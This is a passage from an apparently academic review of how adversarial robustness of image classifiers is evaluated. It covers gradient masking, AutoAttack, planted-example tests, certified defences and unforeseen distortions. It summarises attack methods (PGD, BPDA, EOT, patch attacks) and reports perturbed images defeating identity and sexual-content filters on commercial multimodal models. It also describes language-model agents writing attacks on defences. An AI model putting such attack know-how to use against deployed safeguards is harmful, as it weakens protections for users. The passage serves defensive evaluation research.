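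Privacy research has made the same mistake of treating a failed optimiser as proof of safety, although it has no direct counterpart to perturbation sets. In a model inversion attack, someone tries to reconstruct a model's training data from the model itself. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) observes that researchers had built defences that change the gradients these attacks rely on, then tested them with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more information.

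Basic attacks also still work on current commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD against publicly available image encoders to create perturbed images, then submitted them to six commercial models that accept images. Attacks on identity recognition and on filters for sexual content succeeded at rates from 22% to 100%. Because these were transfer attacks on deployed products, they show how vulnerable such systems are but do not refute any particular defence's claim.

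### Patch defences with gradients that are hard to use

The perturbation set of a patch attack includes any change to the pixels in a small region of the image, but no change outside it. For instance, someone might hold a printed patch to stop a camera system from detecting them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences against such attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and concluded that those with "complex/stochastic models" are relatively robust to adaptive attacks.

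Their main comparison used 94 types of patch, built with full access to the object detectors. They scored each defence by average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or makes false detections. The mean score was 30.7 without a defence, 76.5 with NutNet (the highest), 76.1 with PAD and 56.2 with DIFFender. These scores do not measure how well the defences resist an attacker who knows about them, because the patches were built to attack undefended detectors.

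Zheng and colleagues therefore also ran adaptive attacks. SAC, which finds patches with a segmentation network and removes them, was easy to bypass, but PAD was largely unaffected. They explain that it is hard to optimise an attack through PAD's gradients because PAD relies on SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model, and on differences in meaning between image regions. DIFFender held up better than NutNet because, they say, the randomness of its diffusion model complicates the attack.

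Both explanations describe obstacles to the search without giving a reason to think that successful patches are rare or absent. Athalye and colleagues found gradients that were hard to optimise in seven of their nine cases, and randomness protected none of the randomised defences once EOT averaged over it. PAD and DIFFender may still be robust. The natural tests would be BPDA with a good stand-in for PAD's segmentation step, EOT with many draws for DIFFender, and, for both, a search that uses only the detectors' scores.

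Such tests are difficult because they take so much computing time. PAD needs about 30 seconds to process one image, so 1,000 attack steps on a single image would take more than eight hours, not counting the time to compute gradients.

The explanation for two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, is different. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network, and Jedi looks for image regions with high entropy, meaning densely varied pixel values. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch needs these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them to avoid detection also weakens the patch. If so, the defences reduce the number of successful patches rather than just making them harder to find. A single low-entropy patch that still fools the detector would refute this argument. Effective patches do not need the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels that LGS looks for, so attackers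 got past it by adding a smoothness term to their loss.

Zheng and colleagues also compared these defences with two certified ones on images containing up to three patches. PAD and NutNet scored above 80 throughout, while the certified defences scored between 68 and 72 on the one- and two-patch images for which they had results. But all the patches came from a single attack that was not adapted to the defences, so the higher scores do not show that PAD and NutNet would withstand patches designed against them. The certified defences guarantee their protection against every patch within their assumed limits on size and number, and an average score under one attack does not measure that guarantee.

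## Telling a failed search from real robustness

When an attack finds few adversarial examples, either the model is robust or the search has failed. For most of the re-tested defences, researchers found out which by writing a better attack. Some checks can reveal a failed search before anyone writes that attack.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that suggest masked gradients. In each, an attack does worse than it would if its search were working.

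- *A one-step attack beats an iterative one.* An iterative attack can take the same step and then keep improving. If it finds fewer adversarial examples, it has probably got stuck.
- *A black-box attack beats a white-box one.* A white-box attacker can run every black-box attack and has the gradients as well. The thermometer-encoded network with adversarial training showed this sign, because a transfer attack did better than its developers' white-box attack.
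- *An attack with no distance limit sometimes fails.* Such an attacker may submit any image at all, including one that the model puts in another class. Every model that gives more than one answer therefore has 0% robust accuracy without a limit.
- *Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses.* Random sampling uses no information about the model, so a working gradient search should do better.
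- *A larger distance limit brings no more success.* A larger ball contains the smaller one and usually many more adversarial examples.

The two-pixel model with a budget of 0.08 shows four of these signs. PGD started from the original input never moves, so it fails at every distance limit and with no limit. Random sampling finds adversarial examples. A black-box attack can compare the margin at (0.54, 0.56), which is −0.1, with the margin at (0.70, 0.40), which is 0.3, and step towards the lower one. But a one-step attack does no better than PGD, because both rely on the same zero gradient, so an evaluator who checked only whether one-step attacks beat PGD would miss the masking.

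The last sign is the least conclusive, because accuracy can also stay level when the larger ball contains no new adversarial examples, as in the two-pixel model between budgets of 0.02 and 0.07.

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case of masking. Many researchers still treated it as a complete test and concluded that a defence showing none of them did not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use the list this way and gives a counterexample.

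The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the spread of the values in the layer, and the network learns the scale $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. PNI's developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise and attacked it with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. For EOT, they averaged 25 draws per step. The table shows accuracy under attack for a version of PNI that adds noise to the weights.

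| Model and attack | $L_\infty$ radius 2/255 | $L_\infty$ radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, PGD | 65.44% | 50.94% |
| PNI, PGD | 70.26% | 60.60% |
| PNI, PGD with EOT | 62.70% | 44.50% |

At the larger radius, the noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points, but when the attack used EOT, the noisy network did worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in all sixteen versions they tested, six of them on a transformer, a different type of network.

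The noise makes each gradient less accurate but still useful, which may explain why the warning signs did not appear. Even without EOT, PGD at radius 4/255 reduced accuracy to 60.60%, compared with 71.24% for the one-step attack. The iterative attack was still stronger, as it should be, so a search can pass this check even when it misses a sixth of the test images.

Popovic and colleagues relied on the PNI developers' paper for the result that PNI passes the checklist, and did not repeat the checks. If that result is correct, PNI alone shows that a defence can pass the checklist and still mask its gradients. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with EOT to the checklist, but accept that some masking might still go undetected.

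### What AutoAttack covers

AutoAttack reduces the risk that an evaluator picks a weak attack or bad settings. Two of its four attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that halves its step size depending on how the loss is progressing. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the difference-of-logits ratio, which divides one difference between class scores by another. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so large scores alone can't make the loss vanish when a model is very confident. The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that uses random search without gradients. If Square succeeds on many images that the gradient attacks could not break, that is one of the warning signs above.

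Different attacks can give very different accuracy figures for the same model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that changes how a network arranges its internal features. The defended model's accuracy was 32.32% under the developers' own PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB.

AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble, so it doesn't replace components that block gradients, although it has a separate version for randomised models. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) used it as a baseline in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, and had to add BPDA, which makes this replacement, for defences with non-differentiable parts. They note that every gradient-based attack in the ensemble would have failed against these defences without it. AutoAttack also did poorly against some of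 the detectors they tested, because none of its attacks suited those detectors.

### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a way to test an evaluator's attack. They alter the defended model so that every test input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the permitted distance, then run the attack on the altered model. If the attack misses these planted examples, its failure on the original model is no evidence of robustness.

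The basic version works for any classifier that ends in a linear layer. Call everything before that layer the feature extractor $f^*$. For a test input $x$ and radius $\varepsilon$, the test has five steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the ball around $x$, and other random points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$. Count $x$ itself among the inner points.
2. Compute the features $f^*$ of all these points.
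3. Train a new linear layer $g$ to answer 0 on the inner points and 1 on the boundary points.
4. If $g$ cannot separate the two groups perfectly, skip this input.
5. Attack the new classifier $g(f^*(\cdot))$, starting from $x$.

The new classifier outputs 0 at $x$ and 1 at every boundary point, so each boundary point is an adversarial example. The feature extractor is unchanged, so it keeps any rounding, noise or unusual activation function that obstructed the original attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale $g$ so that its scores have the same range as the original model's, since some attacks fail on very large or very small scores.

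The attack's test score is the share of inputs on which it succeeds, and a score of at least 0.95 is a pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search that evaluates the model about as many times as the attack does. If the random search succeeds nearly as often, the planted examples were too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences for $L_\infty$ balls, and the original attacks failed it on eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences. Zimmermann's team then broke the other two, which is the best evidence that the test can flag a bad evaluation before anyone has broken the defence.

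On one of the two defences, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code let the statistics of the network's normalisation layers change during the attack, which changed the model's behaviour. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell from the claimed 60.15% to at most 1%.

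The other was a detector whose developers had attacked only the classifier. Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted examples. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the new task. The inverted version therefore uses planted examples that the detector flags, and an attack must pass both versions. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that also matched the features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

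The test wrongly passed the other two evaluations. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the ensemble of three networks with different numerical precision, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted class when it should have moved them away from the true class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified model classifies every original input correctly, which makes the predicted and true classes the same. For the other defence, random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make them harder to find.

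If the planted examples are too hard to find, a good attack may fail the test. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed it. Stronger attacks on those four defences may exist, or the planted examples may have been harder to find than the natural ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that it still does much better than random search.

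A clear pass is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but not sufficient, because natural adversarial examples may be rarer or harder to reach than planted ones. The test also gives no result for some inputs where the defence really works. In the two-pixel model with a budget of 0.02, every permitted input rounds to the same values, so no final layer could separate inner points from boundary points, and the test would skip the input.

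### Ensembles that look for the smallest perturbation

AutoAttack gives one accuracy at one radius, with no indication of how much lower another attack could push it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use minimum-norm attacks instead, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest one found for input $x$, with $d(x) = 0$ if the model already gets $x$ wrong. The accuracy under attack at every radius then follows from a single set of runs over a dataset $D$:

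$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\{d(x) > \varepsilon\}.$$

The smallest successful perturbation that exists cannot be larger than $d(x)$, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every $\varepsilon$. It also shows two of the warning signs, since if it levels off above zero, larger perturbations bring no more success.

Scionis and colleagues define the attack frontier as the best result that any attack in a pool achieves on each image. Running the full pool takes a lot of computation, so they use a greedy algorithm to divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. At each step, the algorithm gives more queries to the attack that moves the ensemble furthest toward the frontier per query. They chose the allocations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. The table shows how often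 the largest ensemble, with 12,000 queries, was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's standard radius |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| $L_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The largest gap at a standard radius was on an ImageNet model under the $L_2$ norm, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the ensemble left 15.5%. For $L_\infty$ balls at the standard radius, AutoAttack left accuracy an average of 0.2 percentage points lower than the ensemble did.

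The frontier is only the best result from the attacks in the pool, so an ensemble can reach it even when every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples. These attacks all use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool doesn't faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. The method is therefore better at measuring small search errors on ordinary networks than at exposing gradient masking.

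They also propose rejecting a new defence after 4,000 queries if its curve already lies below that of an established defence attacked with 12,000, because further queries can only lower the new curve. This suggestion needs care because the established defence's curve is also just an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. The comparison shows which model did worse against this ensemble, but it doesn't prove which is less robust.

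### Can anyone automate adaptive attacks?

After breaking thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated" and always need tuning to each defence, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen. But they used only known techniques, so a program that tries many combinations of these might automate much of the work.

Yao and colleagues built Adaptive AutoAttack, a program that chooses among attack algorithms and their settings, loss functions, and changes that make the model easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its backward pass with one of three BPDA stand-ins. The program first tries each possible change with a standard attack and keeps the best. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each for its success on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. To save time, it tries 64 candidates on 100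 images, keeps the best quarter and re-tests those on more images. It always checks the attacked images against the unmodified defence.

The program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defended models, and about as many on the other 14. The table compares accuracy under attack on four CIFAR-10 models at an $L_\infty$ radius of about 8/255.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Best attack designed by hand |
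|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model from *RobustBench* | 62.80% | 62.79% | – |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| A detector from the study of thirteen defences | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| A detector with its own adaptive attack | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |

For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues left out the black-box method that had worked best, to see whether the program could find another effective attack. On the last detector, a longer sequence of eight attacks reduced accuracy to 26.87%, lower than the best hand-designed attack had.

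The search program can also choose the stand-ins for a defence's non-differentiable parts, which researchers previously chose by judgement. In one comparison on thermometer encoding, attacks using the identity function as the stand-in reduced accuracy to 18.5%, while those using a small trained network with a non-linear layer reduced it to 3.7%. For JPEG compression, the identity worked best. These results support the view of Tramèr and colleagues that the attack must suit the defence, but they also show that a search can sometimes find a suitable one without an expert.

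The search can also fail. On another adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model, at radius 4/255, accuracy was still 63.56% under the search's usual limit of a few seconds per image for each attack. With a limit of 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%, and the search took about 26 hours. Yao and colleagues also concede that their program can only combine techniques people give it, so people still have to invent new ones.

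Language models could in principle go further, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *AutoAdvExBench*. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 46 on defences whose code they could still run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which rewrites published defences in short, clean code. The model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual $L_\infty$ limit. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

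General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that splits the job into four stages. The best model on the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Succeed with a one-step attack | 13 |
| Succeed with an iterative attack | 11 |

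Half of the model's 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had to deal with gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Other failures were closer to the problem Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels. When obfuscated gradients stopped the iterative attack, the model never found the right fix. Giving it the paper that described a successful attack did not help much.

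On the course's clean code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 defences and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. Since these are versions of published defences, the gap between these scores and those on the original research code suggests that untidy code was a large part of the difficulty. The scores date from March 2025 and may not reflect what current models can do. *Claudini* (2026) reported that language-model agents had devised white-box attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

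The results are evidence against the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, at least when the attack combines known techniques. They do not show that an automated attack can replace an expert when the defence is unfamiliar.

### What a certificate settles

A certificate proves that no attack within a given perturbation set can succeed on a given input, so further searching is unnecessary. If someone reports an adversarial example for a certified input, the proof is wrong, its implementation is wrong, or the altered input lies outside the set.

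Accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified) is the share of test inputs whose robustness is unknown. For the small MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, this was 23.27% of the images before the exact solver settled every case and found more than half of them robust.

Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences had not yet reached the robustness of adversarial training. An evaluator may therefore have to compare a model with 40% certified accuracy with one that keeps 60% accuracy under the best known attacks. The first model's robust accuracy is at least 40%, while the second's could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

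## What happens when the perturbation set changes

A certificate or an accuracy figure applies to one perturbation set. To measure a model's robustness to another set, researchers have to build that set and search it well, because a weak search overstates robustness there just as it does on an $L_\infty$ ball.

### How ImageNet-UA builds its attacks

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of unforeseen attacks by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses distortions that a program can apply to a photograph, such as snow, wood grain and elastic warping. Each distortion is a function $A$ of the image $x$ and a list of latent variables $\delta$, the numbers that control the distortion's details. The perturbation set contains every image that the function can produce within a budget $\varepsilon$:

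$$S^{A,\varepsilon}(x) = \{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The budget limits the latent variables instead of the pixels, so the altered image can have very different pixel values from the original.

For snow, the program places non-zero values at a few points in an empty grid, then runs a filter that turns each value into a snowflake. The latent variables are those values, so the attacker controls how bright each flake is. For elastic warping, the latent variables are a field of small arrows, one per pixel, that show where in the original image each pixel gets its colour. Smoothing the field makes neighbouring pixels move together. For wood grain, the latent variables feed into a pattern of concentric sine waves, $\sin(\sqrt{u^2+v^2})$, which the attack lays over the image.

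All of these functions are differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent variables:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \ell(M(A(x,\delta)), y) = J_A(\delta)^\top\, \nabla_{x'}\, \ell(M(x'), y)\big|_{x' = A(x,\delta)} .$$

The last factor is the gradient that ordinary PGD uses, and the Jacobian $J_A(\delta)$ translates it into changes to the distortion. PGD then searches the latent variables as it does pixel values, projecting them back into their budget after each step. It takes 80 steps for wood grain and 100 for snow and elastic warping.

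Gradients make these attacks much stronger. In one comparison, a randomised grid search that ran the model 1,000 times per image left an average accuracy of 74.1%, while the gradient-based attacks left 7.2%. Engstrom and colleagues found that grid search worked better than gradients for rotations and shifts, but those have only three parameters. A warp of a 224 × 224 image has about 100,000, far too many for a grid to cover.

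The distortion must also leave the correct label unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label the attacked images, and the majority answer was correct for 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of unaltered images. Accuracy was lowest on Glitch, which turns the image grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar. People labelled 80.2% of these images correctly and marked 16.0% as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of a model's errors on Glitch may therefore be on images that people can't identify either.

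### Robustness on one set and accuracy on others

An earlier version of the benchmark tested 48 adversarially trained models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its developers, Kang, Sun and colleagues, trained them against eight attacks at various budgets, and scored each model on an attack $A$ at six distortion sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)} .$$

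$\mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against $A$ at that size. A score of 100 therefore means the model did as well as models trained for the attack, not that it classified every image correctly. The table shows results for increasing $L_\infty$ training budgets, in pixel levels out of 255. The six unforeseen attacks are $L_1$ perturbations, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, a type of striped texture.

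| $L_\infty$ training budget | Score on $L_\infty$ attacks | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who looked only at $L_\infty$ attacks would choose a budget of 16, although a budget of 4 gives better results on the other six attacks. $L_2$ training did better than $L_\infty$ training at any of these budgets, with an average of 50.7. For each attack, however, the best model scored above 80. Adversarial training could thus produce considerable robustness to each of these distortions, but little robustness carried over from $L_\infty$ training.

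The 2023 version replaced this score with UA2, the plain average of the accuracies under eight distortions: JPEG, elastic warping, wood grain, Glitch, Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons), Pixel (uneven pixelation), snow and Gabor noise. The table gives ImageNet results, with an $L_\infty$ test radius of 4/255.

| Model | Unaltered images | $L_\infty$ | Average of eight distortions | Worst single distortion |
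|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, $L_\infty$ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, $L_2$ training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |

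The two ConvNeXt models differ by 58 percentage points on the $L_\infty$ ball but by only about three on the distortions. They also differ in size, design and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The ResNet-50 rows do isolate it, and both kinds of adversarial training helped there. But changes unrelated to attacks can help about as much. At 198 million parameters, the average was 10.6% for the first generation of ConvNeXt and 19.1% for the second, which added self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer.

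Averages also hide how poorly a model performs on the worst distortion. Coloured polygons reduced the $L_\infty$-trained ConvNeXt's accuracy to 2.5%, so an attacker free to choose among the eight distortions would reduce it to 2.5% or lower.

ImageNet-UA requires defenders to let attackers compute gradients, which excludes defences that mask gradients by design. It doesn't exclude models whose gradients can be computed but don't help the attacker, and DINOv2 seems to be one of these. (Kaufmann and colleagues give slightly different figures for DINOv2 elsewhere, but those above agree with its results on the individual distortions.) Its $L_\infty$ accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% at radius 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, a sign that PGD's search may have failed. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran two of the attacks in AutoAttack, accuracy was 0.0% at every radius. The same attacks reduced the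 $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

The distortion attacks also rely on PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be far above its robust accuracy on those perturbation sets. Its lead over the other models is weak evidence of greater robustness until someone attacks it with a better search method.

### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

A model may fail on a new perturbation set because nobody trained it for that set, or because resisting the original set makes it vulnerable to the new one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the second problem occurs for one simple distribution. They call two perturbation sets mutually exclusive if no model's average accuracy across the two is better than guessing.

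In their problem, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0,\\ -y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Each weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but together they can predict it accurately. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, then $\eta = 0.02$, and the sum of the weak features has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100. The sign of this sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

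The attacker may use an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $2\eta$, here 0.04, or an $L_1$ ball of radius 2. The $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so with that budget the attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can barely change the sum of the weak ones. With the $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker can hardly move the strong feature but can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves their sum by 400.

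A model that uses only the weak features therefore keeps 97.6% accuracy under the $L_1$ attack but drops to 2.3% under the $L_\infty$ attack. If $p_0 = 0.95$, a model that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% under the $L_\infty$ attack but drops to 0% under the $L_1$ attack.

No combination of features can resist both attacks. Suppose the label is +1 and the attacker shifts all the weak features down by $2\eta$. The model then receives a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. If the label is instead −1 and the attacker flips the strong feature, the inputs have the same distribution. The correct answers differ, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

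Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers +1 on this mixture, and $b$ the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture, with a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + 1 - b), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + 1 - a),$$

which always add up to 1. These are the accuracies under two particular perturbations, and the worst members of the two balls can only do more damage. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50%, which a model can match by always answering +1.

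Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for $L_\infty$ perturbations paired with rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. A model that relies on the strong feature can fail to locate it among the weak ones, and a model that ignores those positions depends on features that an $L_\infty$ attacker can reverse. The average error is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, so the two perturbation sets are nearly mutually exclusive when $N$ is large.

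The conflict between the two kinds of robustness depends on the attack budgets. With an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.01 in the numerical example, the model that sums the weak features would keep about 84% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack and 97.6% under the $L_1$ attack. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The theorem shows that such a conflict can exist, but measuring its size for photographs requires experiments.

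### Training on several known sets

Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict by training networks against more than one perturbation set. For each training image, they ran an attack within each set, then trained either on all the resulting images or only on the one with the highest loss. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 4/255 and an $L_1$ ball of radius 2000/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under the attacks from both sets.

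| Training | $L_\infty$ | $L_1$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $L_1$ only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, all attacked images | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, only the worst attacked image | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the two aims didn't conflict, one model could reach 66.2% in the last column, the lower of the two specialists' accuracies. The best model came within about five points of this, so the conflict on CIFAR-10 was far milder than in the theorem. The choice of sets matters more than the conflict between them, since the $L_\infty$ specialist lost most of its accuracy as soon as the attacker could use $L_1$ perturbations.

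Results for rotations and shifts were similar. A network trained only on the $L_\infty$ ball kept 8.7% accuracy against the two sets together, one trained only on rotations and shifts kept 0.0%, and one trained on the worse of the two attacks kept 65.7%. The networks trained on two sets reached 100% accuracy on their training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised images because they failed to learn features that resist both attacks.

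Results were worse on MNIST, where the best network trained against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ perturbations kept only 52.4% accuracy against all three, partly because of gradient masking. Attackers may also combine two kinds of perturbation in one image, and training on each kind separately doesn't fully protect against this.

Training on several perturbation sets may help little against a set that isn't among them. On the earlier ImageNet-UA, joint training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks took twice the computation of $L_2$ training but raised the average score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint training on $L_\infty$ and elastic attacks never matched the best model trained only on elastic attacks, even on elastic warping.

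Meta Noise Generation, a later method, trains a second network to produce useful perturbations for several $L_p$ balls. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, the resulting model averaged 51.1% under the eight distortions, compared with 39.8% for $L_\infty$ training. In their main text, Kaufmann and colleagues describe the gain as a rise from 21.4%, but that was the result for $L_2$ training, the weaker of the two baselines.

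### Limiting how much the features can change

Dai and colleagues asked when training on a source set $S$ gives any assurance about a larger, unknown target set $T$. They split the model into a feature extractor $h$ and a classifier $g$ that acts on the features. The variation of $h$ over a perturbation set measures how far apart an attacker can push the features:

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

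Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the model's expected worst-case losses on the two sets. Suppose that the classifier's output changes by at most $\sigma$ times any change in the features, and that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times any change in that output. Then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T).$$

To prove the bound, let $x^*$ be the point in $T(x)$ with the highest loss. The unaltered input $x$ is in $S(x)$, so the highest loss on $S(x)$ is at least the loss at $x$. The extra loss on $T(x)$ is therefore at most the loss at $x^*$ minus the loss at $x$, which is at most $\rho\sigma\|h(x^*) - h(x)\|_2$. Both points are in $T(x)$, so the distance between their features cannot exceed the maximum in the definition of variation. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

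A defender who doesn't know $T$ can't compute $V(h, T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function $s$, an increasing function that approaches zero as its argument does, such that

$$V(h, T) \le s(V(h, S))$$

for every feature extractor the defender might learn. If $s$ exists, reducing variation on the known set also reduces the bound on the extra loss. For example, if the features are linear in the input and $T$ is a ball with twice the radius of $S$, the variation exactly doubles, so $s(v) = 2v$.

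An expansion function does not always exist. If $S(x)$ contains only the unaltered input, every feature extractor has zero variation on it, however much its features change elsewhere. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for well-behaved linear features when the attacker adds a second $L_p$ ball to the source ball. For neural networks they have only measurements. They plotted variation on several larger sets against variation on the source, using 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each source, and the points stayed below a straight line of fairly small slope.

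Their defence, variation regularisation, adds the variation on the known set to the usual loss of adversarial training:

$$\min_{g,h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(g(h(x')), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

To estimate the second term, PGD moves two copies of the image around the set until their features are as far apart as possible. The weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty.

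The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The source is an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 or an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.5. The last column adds elastic warping, recolouring, and larger $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ balls to the source.

| Training | Unaltered images | Source set | Source and warping | Source and all added sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, no penalty | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
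| $L_\infty$, with penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| $L_2$, no penalty | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| $L_2$, with penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

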